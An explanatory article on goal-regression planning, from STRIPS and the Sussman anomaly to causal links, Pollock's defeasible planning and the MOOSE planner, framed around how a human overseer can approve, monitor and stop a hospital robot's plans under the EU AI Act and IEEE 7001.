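# Goal-regression planning and the explanation of plans to human overseers

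## What does a person overseeing an automated planner have to do?

Automated planning is the part of artificial intelligence that deals with working out a course of action before anyone acts. A planner is a program that takes a description of a situation, a list of available actions and a goal, and returns a series of actions leading from the situation to the goal. A goal-regression planner builds that series backward from the goal. It finds an action that would achieve the goal, works out what must be true before that action can happen, and does the same for each of those conditions until the ones that remain are already true.

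Because the planner works from a written description, a person can read the purpose and prerequisites of every step in the finished plan. This matters wherever a person is responsible for what a machine does. The overseer is the person who approves an autonomous system's plans, watches them run, and can stop or change them. Explaining a plan is meant to help the overseer catch wrong steps by showing what each step is for and what it depends on. Whether it can reasonably be expected to help depends on what the overseer's job involves.

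### A robot, a medical kit and a chair

A hospital robot is in a ward, and the staff want a medical kit that is in a storeroom. The robot has one gripper, which is free. The ward also contains a chair, which is irrelevant to the errand and included for that reason. The example is adapted from *Satisficing and Optimal Generalised Planning via Goal Regression (Extended Version)* (Chen, Hofmann and colleagues, 2025), in which a robot brings a cake from a backyard to a kitchen that also contains a dog.

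The planner represents the situation as a set of facts: `atRobot(ward)`, `at(kit, storeroom)`, `at(chair, ward)` and `handFree`. A **state** is the set of facts that are true at a given moment. Any fact missing from the set counts as false, so nobody has to write down that the robot is not holding the kit. Planning researchers call this convention the closed-world assumption.

The **goal** is also a set of facts, but it contains only `at(kit, ward)`. A state satisfies the goal if it contains that fact, whatever else it contains. So the goal doesn't specify where the robot ends up or when the kit arrives.

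An **action** changes the state. Each action has **preconditions**, the facts that must hold before the robot can take it, and **effects**, which come in two kinds. An add effect is a fact that the action makes true, and a delete effect is a fact that it makes false. The robot has three kinds of action:

| Action | Preconditions | Add effects | Delete effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| move(from, to) | robot is at *from* | robot is at *to* | robot is at *from* |
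| pickUp(object, place) | robot is at *place*; object is at *place*; gripper is free | robot is holding object | object is at *place*; gripper is free |
| putDown(object, place) | robot is at *place*; robot is holding object | object is at *place*; gripper is free | robot is holding object |

If the preconditions of an action *a* all hold in a state *s*, the next state follows by simple bookkeeping: take away the delete effects, then put in the add effects. In symbols, with "∖" for removing facts and "∪" for joining two sets,

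next state = (*s* ∖ del(*a*)) ∪ add(*a*).

A **plan** is a sequence of actions in which each action's preconditions hold when its turn comes and the last state satisfies the goal. (Some planners leave the order of certain steps open, but the simple version will do for now.) For the kit, the plan has four steps:

1. move(ward, storeroom). The robot is now in the storeroom, and so is the kit.
2. pickUp(kit, storeroom). The robot is holding the kit. The gripper is no longer free, and the kit is no longer "at" any place.
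3. move(storeroom, ward). The robot is back in the ward, still holding the kit.
4. putDown(kit, ward). The kit is in the ward and the gripper is free again.

The chair stays in the ward throughout.

The table of actions and the kinds of fact that can appear in a state make up the **domain model**, the planner's written description of what can be true and what each action needs and changes. The table doesn't include weight, so the model allows the robot to pick up the chair, however heavy it is. A six-step sequence in which the robot lifts the chair, puts it down again and then fetches the kit also meets the definition of a plan. Chen and colleagues distinguish satisficing planning, which accepts any plan, from optimal planning, which accepts only the shortest. Satisficing planning would accept the chair-lifting plan, so an overseer who is told that a plan is valid can't assume that it is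 sensible.

### Approving, noticing, stopping

Overseeing a planner can be divided into three tasks: approving a plan before it runs, noticing when it has stopped working, and stopping or changing it.

To approve the plan, the overseer has to read its four steps and also know that the goal is what the staff want (a kit somewhere in the ward, or a kit at a particular bed?), that the starting facts are true, and that no step does damage the model leaves out. If the stock list is a day old and a colleague has since taken the kit, the plan will still follow correctly from the listed facts, but the robot will stop at step 2. The overseer also needs the power to refuse the plan or send it back with a correction. The robot has to wait for the answer, because nobody has meaningfully approved a plan that starts automatically after a three-second countdown.

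To notice trouble, the overseer has to know which facts the *remaining* steps depend on and have some means of observing them, such as a camera, a stock system or a phone call to the storeroom. Many things change in a hospital while the robot is on its way to the storeroom, and nearly all of them are irrelevant to the plan. The plan still works if somebody moves the chair, for example. But if somebody removes the kit, the plan will fail, and the overseer can't tell this by watching the robot, which is still rolling along the corridor exactly as the plan prescribes.

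Stopping the robot may take only the press of a button, but the overseer needs to know what state the stop will leave things in. If the robot halts between steps 2 and 3, the kit will be in its gripper, and anyone who looks for it on the storeroom shelf won't find it. It might be better to let the robot finish, or to have it put the kit back first. To change the plan, the overseer also needs a way to give the robot a different goal, forbid a step or correct a fact, and some idea of what will happen as a result.

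### What makes an overseer effective

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) gives the most useful account for judging how much of this a better explanation can supply. The group, which includes computer scientists, philosophers, psychologists and lawyers, takes the purpose of oversight to be mainly reducing risk. They argue that a person oversees a system effectively if and only if four conditions hold.

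- *Causal power.* The person can make a real difference to the system or its effects. A mere observer has no such power, and neither does someone with a broken stop button, which Sterz and colleagues class as a "pseudo-option".
- *Epistemic access.* The person knows enough about the situation: what the system is doing, what the risks are, which interventions exist and what each would lead to. Perfect knowledge isn't necessary.
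- *Self-control.* The person can decide on a course of action and carry it through. Exhaustion undermines this, and so does a job so dull that any normal person's attention drifts.
- *Fitting intentions.* The person wants to reduce the risk, and gives other people's interests their due weight.

On their account, a person who meets the first three conditions is morally responsible, so an effective overseer is a morally responsible person with the right intentions. They deliberately leave words like "sufficient" vague, because overseeing a system that diagnoses cancer requires deeper knowledge than overseeing a robot that carries bandages.

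All three tasks draw on all four conditions. A nurse who approves the robot's plans may also have a patient waiting for the kit. Even with a working "refuse" button and a clear display, the nurse may approve a doubtful plan because the patient needs the kit now. Sterz and colleagues call this a role conflict and count it as a threat to fitting intentions. They also point out that time pressure can reduce causal power, since an overseer who has only a fraction of a second to override a plan can hardly do so. An overseer who must file a report after every override may stop overriding.

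Sterz and colleagues sort the things that help or hinder oversight by the condition each one affects. They place measures that make a system understandable, including explanations, what-if analyses and log files, under epistemic access alone. If they are right, even an excellent explanation of the kit plan does not improve the other three conditions. Their argument is conceptual, and they say that some of the sorting needs empirical work. One could object that a good explanation might also keep a bored overseer interested, which would help with self-control. Still, it seems a sound default to expect explanations to improve what overseers know and to rely on other measures for the remaining conditions.

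Sterz and colleagues' account differs from the three tasks in one respect, because it treats monitoring a system's performance as an extra duty that an overseer may have, outside oversight proper. On that view, noticing that the robot is slow would not be oversight, but noticing that an urgent kit will never arrive surely would be, because someone may come to harm. For a robot in a hospital, there is no sharp line between the two.

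### What the EU AI Act and IEEE 7001 require

Legislators have written a version of these conditions into law. The EU AI Act, the European Union's general statute on artificial intelligence, deals with human oversight in Article 14, which covers the systems that the Act classes as high-risk. The consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page requires providers to design such systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The people in charge must be able, "as appropriate and proportionate", to do five things:

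- understand the system's capacities and limitations and monitor its operation, so as to detect anomalies;
- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or override or reverse its output;
- intervene, or interrupt the system so that it halts in a safe state.

The last item fits the robot with the kit in its gripper, because halting is not enough if where or how the robot halts causes harm. Article 14 does not mention plans or require a reason for each step, but an explanation would be one way to enable people to monitor the system and interpret its output. Sterz and colleagues also find a gap in the list, which refers to a system's output but never to its input. This gap is serious for a planner, because the input includes the starting facts and the goal. An overseer who understands the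 four steps will still miss the most likely source of failure if they cannot check whether the kit is in the storeroom.

As of December 2026, these duties do not yet apply. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending regulation in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them but did not change the wording of Article 14. According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, the high-risk rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to the sensitive uses in the Act's Annex III, such as biometric identification, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in the regulated products that Annex I covers.

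A delivery robot may fall under the EU's machinery rules instead. The same amendment stopped Article 14 from applying directly to machinery and told the European Commission to add matching requirements to those rules, to apply by 2 August 2028. A robot that drives around a hospital is probably machinery in the legal sense, but it is harder to say whether its planner counts as high-risk. The amended Act excludes AI that serves only efficiency or convenience from the category of safety components, but includes AI whose failure would endanger health. The planner might therefore count as a safety component if the robot fetches emergency kits, but not if it only fetches spare blankets.

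IEEE 7001, a technical standard that the engineering body IEEE (2022) makes available free of charge, addresses explanation more directly. It sets testable levels of transparency for autonomous systems, including care robots. *IEEE P7001* (Winfield, Booth and colleagues, 2021) describes the draft, which has a scale from 0 to 5 for each of five groups: users, the general public, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers or expert witnesses. For users of a robot, level 1 requires a manual and level 2 an interactive version of it. Level 3 requires a function that answers the question "why did you just do that?" with a displayed or spoken explanation of the robot's previous action. Level 4 requires a function that answers questions of the form "what would you do if…?", and the draft leaves level 5 undefined.

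Designers are supposed to choose which of these levels to meet according to an assessment of ethical risk, and a system complies with the draft if it reaches level 1 for a single group. Winfield and colleagues consider a fictional hospital vacuum-cleaning robot and conclude that it needs no "why" function, because it has only a few behaviours and can signal them with lights and sounds. A manufacturer could argue the same for the kit robot, at least while it has only three kinds of action.

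The level 3 question is also about something the robot has already done. That suits a user whom the robot has just surprised, but someone approving a plan needs to know beforehand why the robot *will* go to the storeroom. The draft's scale for users also doesn't include "why not?" questions or questions that compare one option with another, both of which *A Scoresheet for Explainable AI* (2025) adds to its own list of things to check.

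Winfield and colleagues report that the drafters disagreed about whether a log is enough or the system must also put the information in context. An explanation spares the overseer some of the interpretation that a log requires, but it may introduce errors or bias. With a planner, it helps to distinguish four things. A *plan record* lists the finished plan's steps, their order, the facts that one step supplies to another, and what must hold at each point for the rest of the plan to work. A *search trace* is the log of what the planner tried and rejected before it arrived at that plan. An *explanation* is an answer to a particular person's question about the plan, selected and worded for that person. A *guarantee* is a proof that the plan will reach the goal if the starting facts are true and the actions work as the domain model describes.

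## How does a planner work backward from a goal to a plan?

A goal-regression planner can supply the conditions in the plan record because it computes them while finding the plan. It repeats one operation, which takes a set of facts and an action and works out what must be true before the action for those facts to hold after it.

### One step back

Suppose that all the facts in a set *g* should hold after some action *a*. **Goal regression** means computing what must hold before *a* for that to happen. The answer is

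regr(*g*, *a*) = (*g* ∖ add(*a*)) ∪ pre(*a*), provided that del(*a*) and *g* have no fact in common.

The planner removes from *g* the facts that *a* makes true, since they don't have to hold beforehand. It adds the preconditions of *a*, because the robot can't take the action without them. Since *a* doesn't affect the other facts in *g*, they must already hold before it, so the planner keeps them. The proviso excludes actions that would make part of *g* false. For example, picking the kit up in the ward can't be the last step of a plan to get the kit into the ward, because it deletes `at(kit, ward)`.

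The formula is useful because, in every state that contains the regressed facts, *a* is possible and leads to a state in which all of *g* holds (Suda, 2013, *Duality in STRIPS planning*).

Planners that search backward usually also apply a test of relevance, which requires *a* to add at least one fact in *g*. Chen and colleagues build this test into their definition of regression, while Suda leaves it out and treats it as a matter of efficiency. A plan can be valid even if it includes irrelevant actions. If the robot drives back to the storeroom after delivering the kit, the five-step sequence is still a plan because the kit is still in the ward. But regressing "kit in ward" over that extra drive gives "kit in ward and robot in ward", which is harder to achieve than the original goal. Regressing over any irrelevant action keeps everything in the old condition and may add more, so a search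 can skip all such actions and still find a plan if one exists.

### The kit plan, read from the end

Applying the formula to the last step of the kit plan, then to the step before it, and so on, gives five conditions:

| Point in the plan | What must hold for the remaining steps to work |
|---|---|
| After putDown(kit, ward) | kit in ward |
| Before putDown(kit, ward) | robot in ward; robot holding kit |
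| Before move(storeroom, ward) | robot in storeroom; robot holding kit |
| Before pickUp(kit, storeroom) | robot in storeroom; kit in storeroom; gripper free |
| Before move(ward, storeroom) | robot in ward; kit in storeroom; gripper free |

Between the third row and the fourth, the planner removes "robot holding kit" because picking up the kit makes that fact true. It keeps "robot in storeroom", which is also one of the action's preconditions, and adds the other two preconditions, "kit in storeroom" and "gripper free". Each row is a **regressed condition**, which is what must be true at that moment for the remaining steps to be possible and to reach the goal. All three facts in the bottom row hold in the starting state, so the four steps form a plan.

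The chair appears in none of the rows, and nobody had to mark it as irrelevant. No action in the plan needs a fact about the chair, so the formula never adds one.

A regressed condition therefore describes many states. "Robot in ward; robot holding kit" covers every state in which those two facts hold, wherever the chair is. *Decision-Theoretic Planning* (2011) calls goal regression an abstraction technique for this reason. The planner doesn't have to pick one final state to aim for.

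### Finding the plan by backward search

So far the plan was given and only the conditions had to be computed. To find a plan, the planner must also choose which action to regress over. The procedure is short:

1. Take the goal as the current condition and start with an empty plan.
2. If every fact in the current condition holds in the starting state, stop and return the plan.
3. Otherwise, list the actions that add at least one fact in the condition and delete none.
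4. Choose one of them, put it at the front of the plan, regress the condition over it, and go back to line 2. If the list is empty, return to an earlier choice and try another action.

The search branches at line 4. For the goal "kit in ward" there is only one candidate, putDown(kit, ward). The condition then becomes "robot in ward; robot holding kit", and three actions qualify:

- *move(storeroom, ward)* supplies the robot's position and leads to the plan in the table.
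- *pickUp(kit, ward)* supplies the kit in the gripper. Regressing over it gives "robot in ward; kit in ward; gripper free", which includes the original goal. The planner would be getting the kit into the ward in order to get the kit into the ward. The textbook chapter *Regression Planning* has a rule for such circles: drop any condition that contains all of an earlier condition on the same path.
- *pickUp(kit, storeroom)* also supplies the kit in the gripper. Regressing over it gives "robot in ward; robot in storeroom; kit in storeroom; gripper free", so the robot would have to be in two places at once.

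The last of these conditions can never hold, but the formula doesn't exclude it. Every move deletes the robot's old position when it adds the new one, so a robot that starts in one place can never be in two places at once. But this is a fact about all possible sequences of actions, and no single row of the action table contains it. The planner could therefore waste a lot of time regressing from the impossible condition. It wouldn't produce a wrong plan, because no starting state with the robot in one place would match.

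One remedy is to describe the robot's position as a variable with a single value, as *Regression Planning* does, so that two positions are a visible contradiction. Another is to work out beforehand which pairs of facts can never both be true, known as mutexes (short for "mutually exclusive"). But according to *An Empirical Study of the Effects of Spurious Transitions on Abstraction-based Heuristics* (2017), methods that find mutexes quickly usually miss some, so a few impossible conditions may go undetected.

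The relevance test can also admit pointless actions. When the condition is "robot in storeroom; kit in storeroom; gripper free", the action putDown(chair, storeroom) passes the test because it frees the gripper. If the planner follows that branch, it can return a six-step plan in which the robot carries the chair to the storeroom, puts it down and then fetches the kit. Every step in this plan supplies a fact that a later step or the goal needs. An overseer who asked why the robot puts the chair down would be told, truthfully, that this frees the gripper, even though the step is pointless. A breadth-first search, which tries all shorter plans before any longer one, would find the four-step plan first.

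### What STRIPS did

Planning researchers call the language of preconditions, add effects and delete effects "STRIPS", after a program from the Stanford Research Institute. The program itself only partly used the search described above. Nilsson and Fikes (1970) described its design in *STRIPS* while they were still building it. The program compares the current state with the goal and looks for an action whose add effects would reduce the difference. The preconditions of that action become a subgoal. This is backward reasoning, but as soon as the preconditions of a selected action hold in the current state, the program applies the action forward, computes the new state and continues from there.

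On the kit errand, such a program could select putDown, then pickUp because the robot isn't holding the kit, then move(ward, storeroom) because the robot isn't in the storeroom. The preconditions of this move already hold, so the program would apply it and continue from a state in which the robot is in the storeroom. At each point it stores a complete state and a list of unmet goals, but no single condition that sums up everything the remaining steps require.

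A worked example from Nilsson and Fikes shows the advantage of mixing the two directions. A robot is at place *a*, object B is at *b* and object C is at *c*. The goal is to have B at *k* and C anywhere but *c*. The program first plans to go to *c* and push C away, leaving C's destination open. It then finds that the robot must be at *b* to push B, and fills in *b* as C's destination. The finished plan is to go to *c*, push C to *b* and then push B to *k*, so moving C out of the way also brings the robot to B.

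### Two goals that get in each other's way

The two goals in that example happened not to conflict. According to Chen and colleagues, early planning researchers assumed that a planner could split a joint goal into its parts and achieve them independently. The Sussman anomaly, a problem with three toy blocks named after Gerald Sussman's 1973 doctoral thesis, shows that this approach can fail.

Block C sits on block A, and block B stands beside them on the table. The robot can move one block at a time, and only if nothing is on top of it. The goal is a tower with A on B and B on C. Suppose the planner starts with "A on B". The robot takes C off A and puts A on B. To put B on C, it must take A off again, which undoes "A on B". Suppose instead that the planner starts with "B on C". The robot can do this at once, but A is then at the bottom of a stack of three, and the robot has to take the stack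 apart to reach it.

Richard Waldinger's *Achieving Several Goals Simultaneously* (1977) offered a remedy, which combines regression with protection. The planner makes a plan for one goal and marks that goal as protected. If it can't achieve the other goal at the end of the plan without destroying something protected, it passes the other goal back over the last step and tries to achieve it earlier. For the tower, this works as follows:

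1. The plan for "A on B" is to move C to the table and then move A onto B.
2. Adding "move B onto C" at the end would break "A on B", which is protected.
3. The planner therefore regresses "B on C" over the last step. Moving A onto B neither adds nor deletes this fact, so "B on C" must hold before A moves.
4. At that earlier point C is on the table and all three blocks are clear. The robot can move B onto C, and this leaves A and B clear, as the last step requires.

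The finished plan moves C to the table, B onto C and A onto B. The regression in line 3 uses an action that does not help achieve "B on C", so a planner that applied the relevance test to that goal alone would never have considered the action.

The backward search described earlier avoids the trap in a different way, because it regresses both goals together as one condition. The last step can be "Move A onto B" but not "Move B onto C", which requires B to be clear while A is on top of it. *Regression Planning* notes that regression can often determine in this way which part of a joint goal to achieve last. Planners still take goals one at a time because doing so is faster when it works. For example, *What Planning Problems Can A Relational Neural Network Solve?* (2023) presents committing to a subgoal order as a way to speed up backward search, and adds constraints to its rules so that the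 subgoals can be achieved one after another.

### Causal links and threats

Waldinger's method inserts a new step at a definite place in a sequence, whereas a partial-order planner delays deciding where a step belongs. A **partial-order plan** fixes the order of two steps only where the order matters. To determine when it does, the planner keeps **causal links**, each recording that one step supplies a fact that a later step needs. The philosopher John Pollock, in *The Logical Foundations of Goal-Regression Planning in Autonomous Agents* (1998), credits causal links to David McAllester and David Rosenblitt, whose planner SNLP dates from 1991.

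To build the kit plan this way, the planner begins with putDown(kit, ward), which needs the robot to be in the ward and holding the kit. It adds pickUp(kit, storeroom) for the one and move(storeroom, ward) for the other. Both of these new steps need the robot to be in the storeroom, and one outward trip can supply that fact to both. The links are then:

| Supplied by | Fact | Needed by |
|---|---|---|
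| starting state | robot in ward | move(ward, storeroom) |
| starting state | kit in storeroom | pickUp(kit, storeroom) |
| starting state | gripper free | pickUp(kit, storeroom) |
| move(ward, storeroom) | robot in storeroom | pickUp(kit, storeroom) |
| move(ward, storeroom) | robot in storeroom | move(storeroom, ward) |
| pickUp(kit, storeroom) | robot holding kit | putDown(kit, ward) |
| move(storeroom, ward) | robot in ward | putDown(kit, ward) |
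| putDown(kit, ward) | kit in ward | goal |

Each step that supplies a fact has to come before the step that needs it. But no link connects the pick-up with the return trip, so the links alone would allow the robot to drive back to the ward *before* it picks up the kit. The return trip deletes "robot in storeroom", which the pick-up depends on. This makes the return trip a **threat**, a step that could delete the fact in a causal link before the plan uses it.

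The planner can remove a threat by moving the dangerous step before the supplier or after the user. Here the return trip depends on the outward trip, so the return trip can't come first and must come after the pick-up. With that one extra constraint, the four steps have only one possible order.

Other plans leave the order of some steps open. Pollock gives the example of baking bread, where it doesn't matter whether the cook first turns on the oven or fetches the flour. A planner that fixed the order arbitrarily might have to change it later, when it merges these steps with others. Waiting until execution to decide may also save effort, because the cook can start with whichever is closer, the oven or the cupboard.

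A planner can also handle a threat by preventing the harmful effect, if that effect occurs only in certain circumstances. Suppose that driving makes the robot drop the kit if its grip is loose. The return trip then threatens "robot holding kit", and reordering won't help because the robot has to drive while it holds the kit. But the planner can add a step that tightens the grip before the trip. UCPOP, a planner that J. Scott Penberthy and Daniel Weld built in 1992, can do this, and planning researchers call the technique confrontation. Pollock also points out that such a threat may be harmless. If the grip is never loose at that point in the plan, the kit won't fall, and an ordering constraint to prevent it would be unnecessary. He reserves "undermining" for threats that would actually break a link. Every effect in the kit robot's own action table is unconditional, so every threat there is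 real.

### Pollock's rules, and why some plans must be provisional

Pollock traces the idea of working back from a goal at least to Aristotle, and reduces it to three rules.

- *Null plan.* If the goal already holds, propose a plan with no steps.
- *Goal regression.* Find an action that would achieve the goal in certain circumstances. Make a plan for getting into those circumstances, and add the action at the end.
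- *Splitting a conjunctive goal.* If the goal is to have two things true together, make a plan for each and merge the plans, keeping the steps, causal links and orderings of both.

A planner has to split a set of conditions because a single action rarely achieves them all. Lighting a fire with a match requires a match and tinder, and usually no one action provides both. But splitting can introduce mistakes. Before the robot can put the kit down in the ward, it must be holding the kit and be in the ward. A planner that splits this pair would plan a trip to the storeroom to get the kit. It could propose the null plan for "robot in ward", since the robot is already there. Each plan is correct by itself, but the merged plan has the robot putting the kit down in the ward while it is still in the storeroom. The trip to the storeroom breaks the link from the starting state to putDown, and reordering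 the steps can't fix this. The planner has to replace the null plan with a return trip.

A conventional planner checks for this kind of interference before it proposes a merged plan. Pollock calls this the safe version of splitting. He proves that, with suitable repairs, the rules are complete, meaning that a planner that follows them and has all the relevant facts about what actions do can find a plan whenever one exists. The proof covers goals that are simple facts, their negations, or several of these joined by "and".

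He then argues that an agent in a complex world can't use the safe version. To check two plans for interference, the planner must determine whether a step in one would undo a condition the other needs. The kit robot can look this up in its action table, which lists every effect. An agent in a complex world has no complete table, so it must work out the consequences of its actions by reasoning, and sometimes by going to look.

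Checking whether two plans interfere may never end, even if the agent uses only ordinary logical deduction. A program can list the consequences of an action one by one and will eventually reach any particular consequence, but no program can confirm in every case that something is *not* a consequence. The agent will therefore eventually find any interference that exists, but if there is none, it may search forever without being able to rule interference out. An agent that insisted on certainty might never finish a plan that needed this check.

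A theorem of Pollock's shows that the trouble remains however a planner searches, even if it doesn't split goals. If a program can list the true statements about what actions do, but no program can decide for every statement about what actions do whether it is true, then no program can list exactly the correct pairs of problem and plan.

His solution is for the agent to propose merged plans *defeasibly*, which means accepting them provisionally. The agent assumes that the two plans are compatible and keeps looking for interference. If it finds some, it withdraws the merged plan and tries to repair it. If it has found none by the time it has to act, it carries out the merged plan. Pollock thinks that people plan this way and that doing so is reasonable, since the alternative is never to act. In a companion report, *Reasoning Defeasibly about Plans* (1998), he describes a planner built within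 his reasoning system OSCAR that works this way.

The argument is sound for the agents he has in mind, but it doesn't apply to a robot with a fixed and finite table of actions and effects, where the check for threats always ends. The drawback is that the planner can only prove that no step interferes with another according to the table, and someone else has to check whether the table is complete. If the storeroom door locks itself behind the robot and the table doesn't mention it, the planner will find no threat.

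### Why many planners search forward

Many later planners search forward instead of regressing goals. They start from the initial state and try possible actions until they reach a state that satisfies the goal. This can mean considering many irrelevant actions, such as picking up each of the fifty chairs in a ward when the goal doesn't involve chairs. *Introduction to AI Planning* (2024) notes that backward search usually has fewer options to consider. But planners also need a heuristic, a quick estimate of how far they still have to go, and good heuristics are hard to design for backward search because its conditions stand for whole sets of states. *Introduction to AI Planning* gives this as the main reason forward search is more common.

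Suda provides some indirect evidence of how much this matters. He proved that every planning problem in the STRIPS language has a mirror image that is solvable exactly when the original is. The mirror image swaps the start and the goal, replacing each with the facts it leaves out, and swaps each action's preconditions with its delete effects. Searching forward in the mirror image involves the same operations as searching backward in the original, so running a forward planner on mirrored problems shows how well it would do if it worked backward. Suda collected 1,564 problems from planning competitions and allowed three minutes for each. The forward planner LAMA solved 1,192 of the originals but only 175 of their mirror images. An older planner, FF, solved 1,009 originals and 136 mirror images.

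These results don't prove that backward search is inherently worse. *What Planning Problems Can A Relational Neural Network Solve?* notes that the two directions take equally long in the worst case. But researchers developed the estimates in LAMA and FF for ordinary problems, and these estimates evidently lose most of their value in reverse.

### Regression returns in MOOSE

MOOSE, the planner that Chen and colleagues introduced in 2025, uses regression to turn plans found by an ordinary planner into general rules. It then uses these rules to solve new problems of the same kind with little or no search.

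Learning begins with a set of small training problems. If a problem has several goals, MOOSE puts them in a random order and takes them one at a time. For each goal it has a conventional planner find a shortest plan from the current state, and it then moves to the state in which that plan ends. It repeats this for up to three different orders of the goals. Next it regresses each single goal through its plan, from the last step to the first, just as in the table for the kit. Every row becomes a rule of the form "if this condition holds and the goal isn't yet achieved, take the remaining steps". Finally MOOSE replaces the particular objects and places with variables, an operation known as lifting. The last two steps of the kit plan give these rules:

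- If the robot is at a place and holding an object that belongs there, put the object down.
- If the robot is holding an object that belongs somewhere else, move there and put the object down.

To solve a new problem, MOOSE tries the rules with the fewest remaining steps first, takes the actions of the first rule that fits, and repeats this until it has achieved all the goals. A blog post from the MOOSE team compares the result to triangle tables, a way of storing plans for reuse that the developers of STRIPS published in 1972 in *Learning and Executing Generalized Robot Plans*.

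The training problems determine which situations the rules cover. In the kit errand, the robot starts in the ward, which is also the kit's destination, so the rule that MOOSE would learn from the full four-step plan applies only when the robot starts at the object's destination. If the robot were waiting in a corridor, none of the four rules from this errand would fit. A training problem in which the robot's starting point, the object's location and the object's destination are all different would give MOOSE a rule for that case.

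Chen and colleagues tested MOOSE on eight domains, or kinds of problem, that involve only facts, and on four that also involve quantities. Each planner had 30 minutes and 8 gigabytes of memory per problem. In a separate test on the eight fact-only domains, the task was to find a shortest plan. There the rules served only to narrow the choices of an existing optimal planner, SymK. The figures for MOOSE are averages over repeated training runs:

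| Task | Test problems | Solved by MOOSE | Best conventional planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any plan, facts only | 720 | 719.6 | 558 (LAMA) |
| Any plan, with quantities | 360 | 360 | 262 (ENHSP) |
| Shortest plan | 240 | 183 | 154 (SymK without the rules) |

The rules also worked on problems far larger than those in training. In one domain, where a robot carries balls, MOOSE learned from problems with at most five balls and solved problems with up to 48,500. Its plans were shorter than LAMA's in five of the eight fact-only domains and longer in the other three.

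The choice of domains helped, because Chen and colleagues picked ones where problems are easy to solve but hard to solve optimally, and they removed route-finding from two of them. They also measured how often taking goals one at a time works, using problems from 38 competition domains. This method returned an answer within the limits for 1,184 problems, and 590 of those answers were valid plans. In Blocksworld, the domain of the three-block tower, none of its 35 answers were valid.

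The proof that the learned rules are sound (they produce only valid plans) and complete (they find a plan whenever one exists) requires three conditions. The goals must be independent, so that achieving them one at a time by shortest plans works in every order. The length of those plans must have an upper limit. And the training set must contain enough problems to cover every case, a number that can grow exponentially with the size of the domain. Guaranteeing shortest plans also requires that some sequence of shortest plans for the single goals adds up to a shortest plan for all of them. This can fail even when the goals are independent. Chen and colleagues construct a case with two goals, each two steps away, where achieving them in turn takes four steps but a three-step plan achieves both.

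Not all of the eight fact-only domains satisfy the independence condition, so the theorem can't account for the whole of MOOSE's near-perfect score.

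## What does a finished plan guarantee, and on what assumptions?

Proving that MOOSE's rules solve a whole class of problems requires strong conditions, such as goals that don't depend on one another. The guarantee for a single finished plan is simpler. If the plan's regressed condition holds at the start, the robot can take every step in turn, and the goal will hold at the end. For the kit errand, the four steps will work from any state in which the robot is in the ward, the kit is in the storeroom and the gripper is free.

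A finished plan's guarantee is a statement about the domain model, and anyone can prove it. Whether it holds in a real hospital depends on assumptions that can't be checked by a proof about the model.

### The proof

Call the steps *a*₁ to *a*ₙ. Let *s*₀ be the starting state and *s*ᵢ the state after step *a*ᵢ. Let *c*ₙ be the goal, and regress it over the steps from last to first, so that *c*ᵢ₋₁ = regr(*c*ᵢ, *a*ᵢ). The regressed condition of the whole plan is then *c*₀. The proof shows that each state *s*ᵢ contains every fact in *c*ᵢ.

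1. The starting state *s*₀ contains *c*₀, by assumption.
2. Suppose that *s*ᵢ₋₁ contains *c*ᵢ₋₁. Regression put the preconditions of *a*ᵢ into *c*ᵢ₋₁, so the robot can take that step.
3. Now pick any fact in *c*ᵢ. If *a*ᵢ adds it, it holds in *s*ᵢ. If not, regression kept it in *c*ᵢ₋₁, so it was already true, and *a*ᵢ doesn't delete it because the proviso in the formula rules that out. Either way, *s*ᵢ contains it.
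4. Repeating lines 2 and 3 up to the last step shows that *s*ₙ contains *c*ₙ, which is the goal.

The reverse is also true, as long as no action both adds and deletes the same fact. If the plan works from some starting state, the preconditions of its last step must have held just before that step. The step can't have deleted any part of the goal, and any part it didn't add must already have been true. The regressed condition consists of exactly those preconditions and the parts of the goal that the step didn't add, so it held before the last step. The same reasoning applies to each earlier step, so the plan works from a state *if and only if* that state contains *c*₀.

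This makes *c*₀ the weakest condition under which the plan works, where a weaker condition is one that holds in more states. Adding "chair in ward" to it would give a condition that is sufficient but stronger than necessary, and an overseer who relied on it would stop the robot whenever somebody moved the chair. Waldinger required his planner to find the weakest condition when it passed a goal back over a step. Two years earlier, in 1975, Edsger Dijkstra had defined the same notion for programs. His weakest precondition holds in exactly those starting states from which a program is certain to finish with the desired result. If the program adds 1 to *x* and the desired result is *x* > 5, the weakest precondition is *x* > 4.

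The condition applies to one sequence of steps. If it is false, those steps won't work, but others might. For example, if a porter has already carried the kit to the ward, "kit in storeroom" is false and the plan fails at step 2, even though the staff have what they wanted.

The formula only covers actions whose effects are always the same. For the robot that drops the kit if it drives with a loose grip, regressing "robot holding kit" over a drive must give "robot holding kit, and grip not loose". Fritz and McIlraith's *Monitoring Plan Optimality During Execution* uses the situation calculus, a logical language that can express this. For each kind of fact, an axiom defines when it holds after an action in terms of what held before, and regression replaces the later fact with that earlier condition. They show that a plan is valid if and only if its regressed condition follows from the theory.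 Their proof is again by induction and relies on Raymond Reiter's regression theorem. Roughly, the theorem says that a statement about the outcome of some actions follows from the whole theory exactly when its regressed version follows from the description of the starting situation. If that description leaves open whether the grip is loose, the plan may still succeed, but its success is not guaranteed.

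### Sound, complete, optimal, and valid in every order

People who call a planner "correct" may mean any of several properties:

| Property | Meaning | On the kit errand |
|---|---|---|
| Soundness | Every plan that the planner returns is valid | The planner never returns a plan that picks the kit up before the robot is in the storeroom |
| Completeness | The planner finds a plan whenever one exists | The planner doesn't report failure, because the four-step plan exists |
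| Optimality | No valid plan is cheaper than the one returned | The planner doesn't return the six-step plan that also lifts the chair |
| Validity in every permitted order | Every order that a partial-order plan allows is a valid plan | The plan doesn't allow the return trip before the pick-up |

A planner can have one of these properties without the others. A planner that never returns a plan is sound, and one that returns the chair-lifting plan may be both sound and complete. Completeness matters most when a planner reports that no plan exists, because that report is weak evidence if the planner can miss plans that do exist.

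Optimality depends on what the planner counts as a cost, which might be steps, minutes or battery charge. A plan can also stop being optimal while it remains valid. If a crowd gathers in the corridor, a longer route may become quicker, but the robot can still get through the corridor and every regressed condition still holds. These conditions come from the goal, which doesn't include time. Fritz and McIlraith therefore store extra conditions with each step for comparing the plan with its alternatives.

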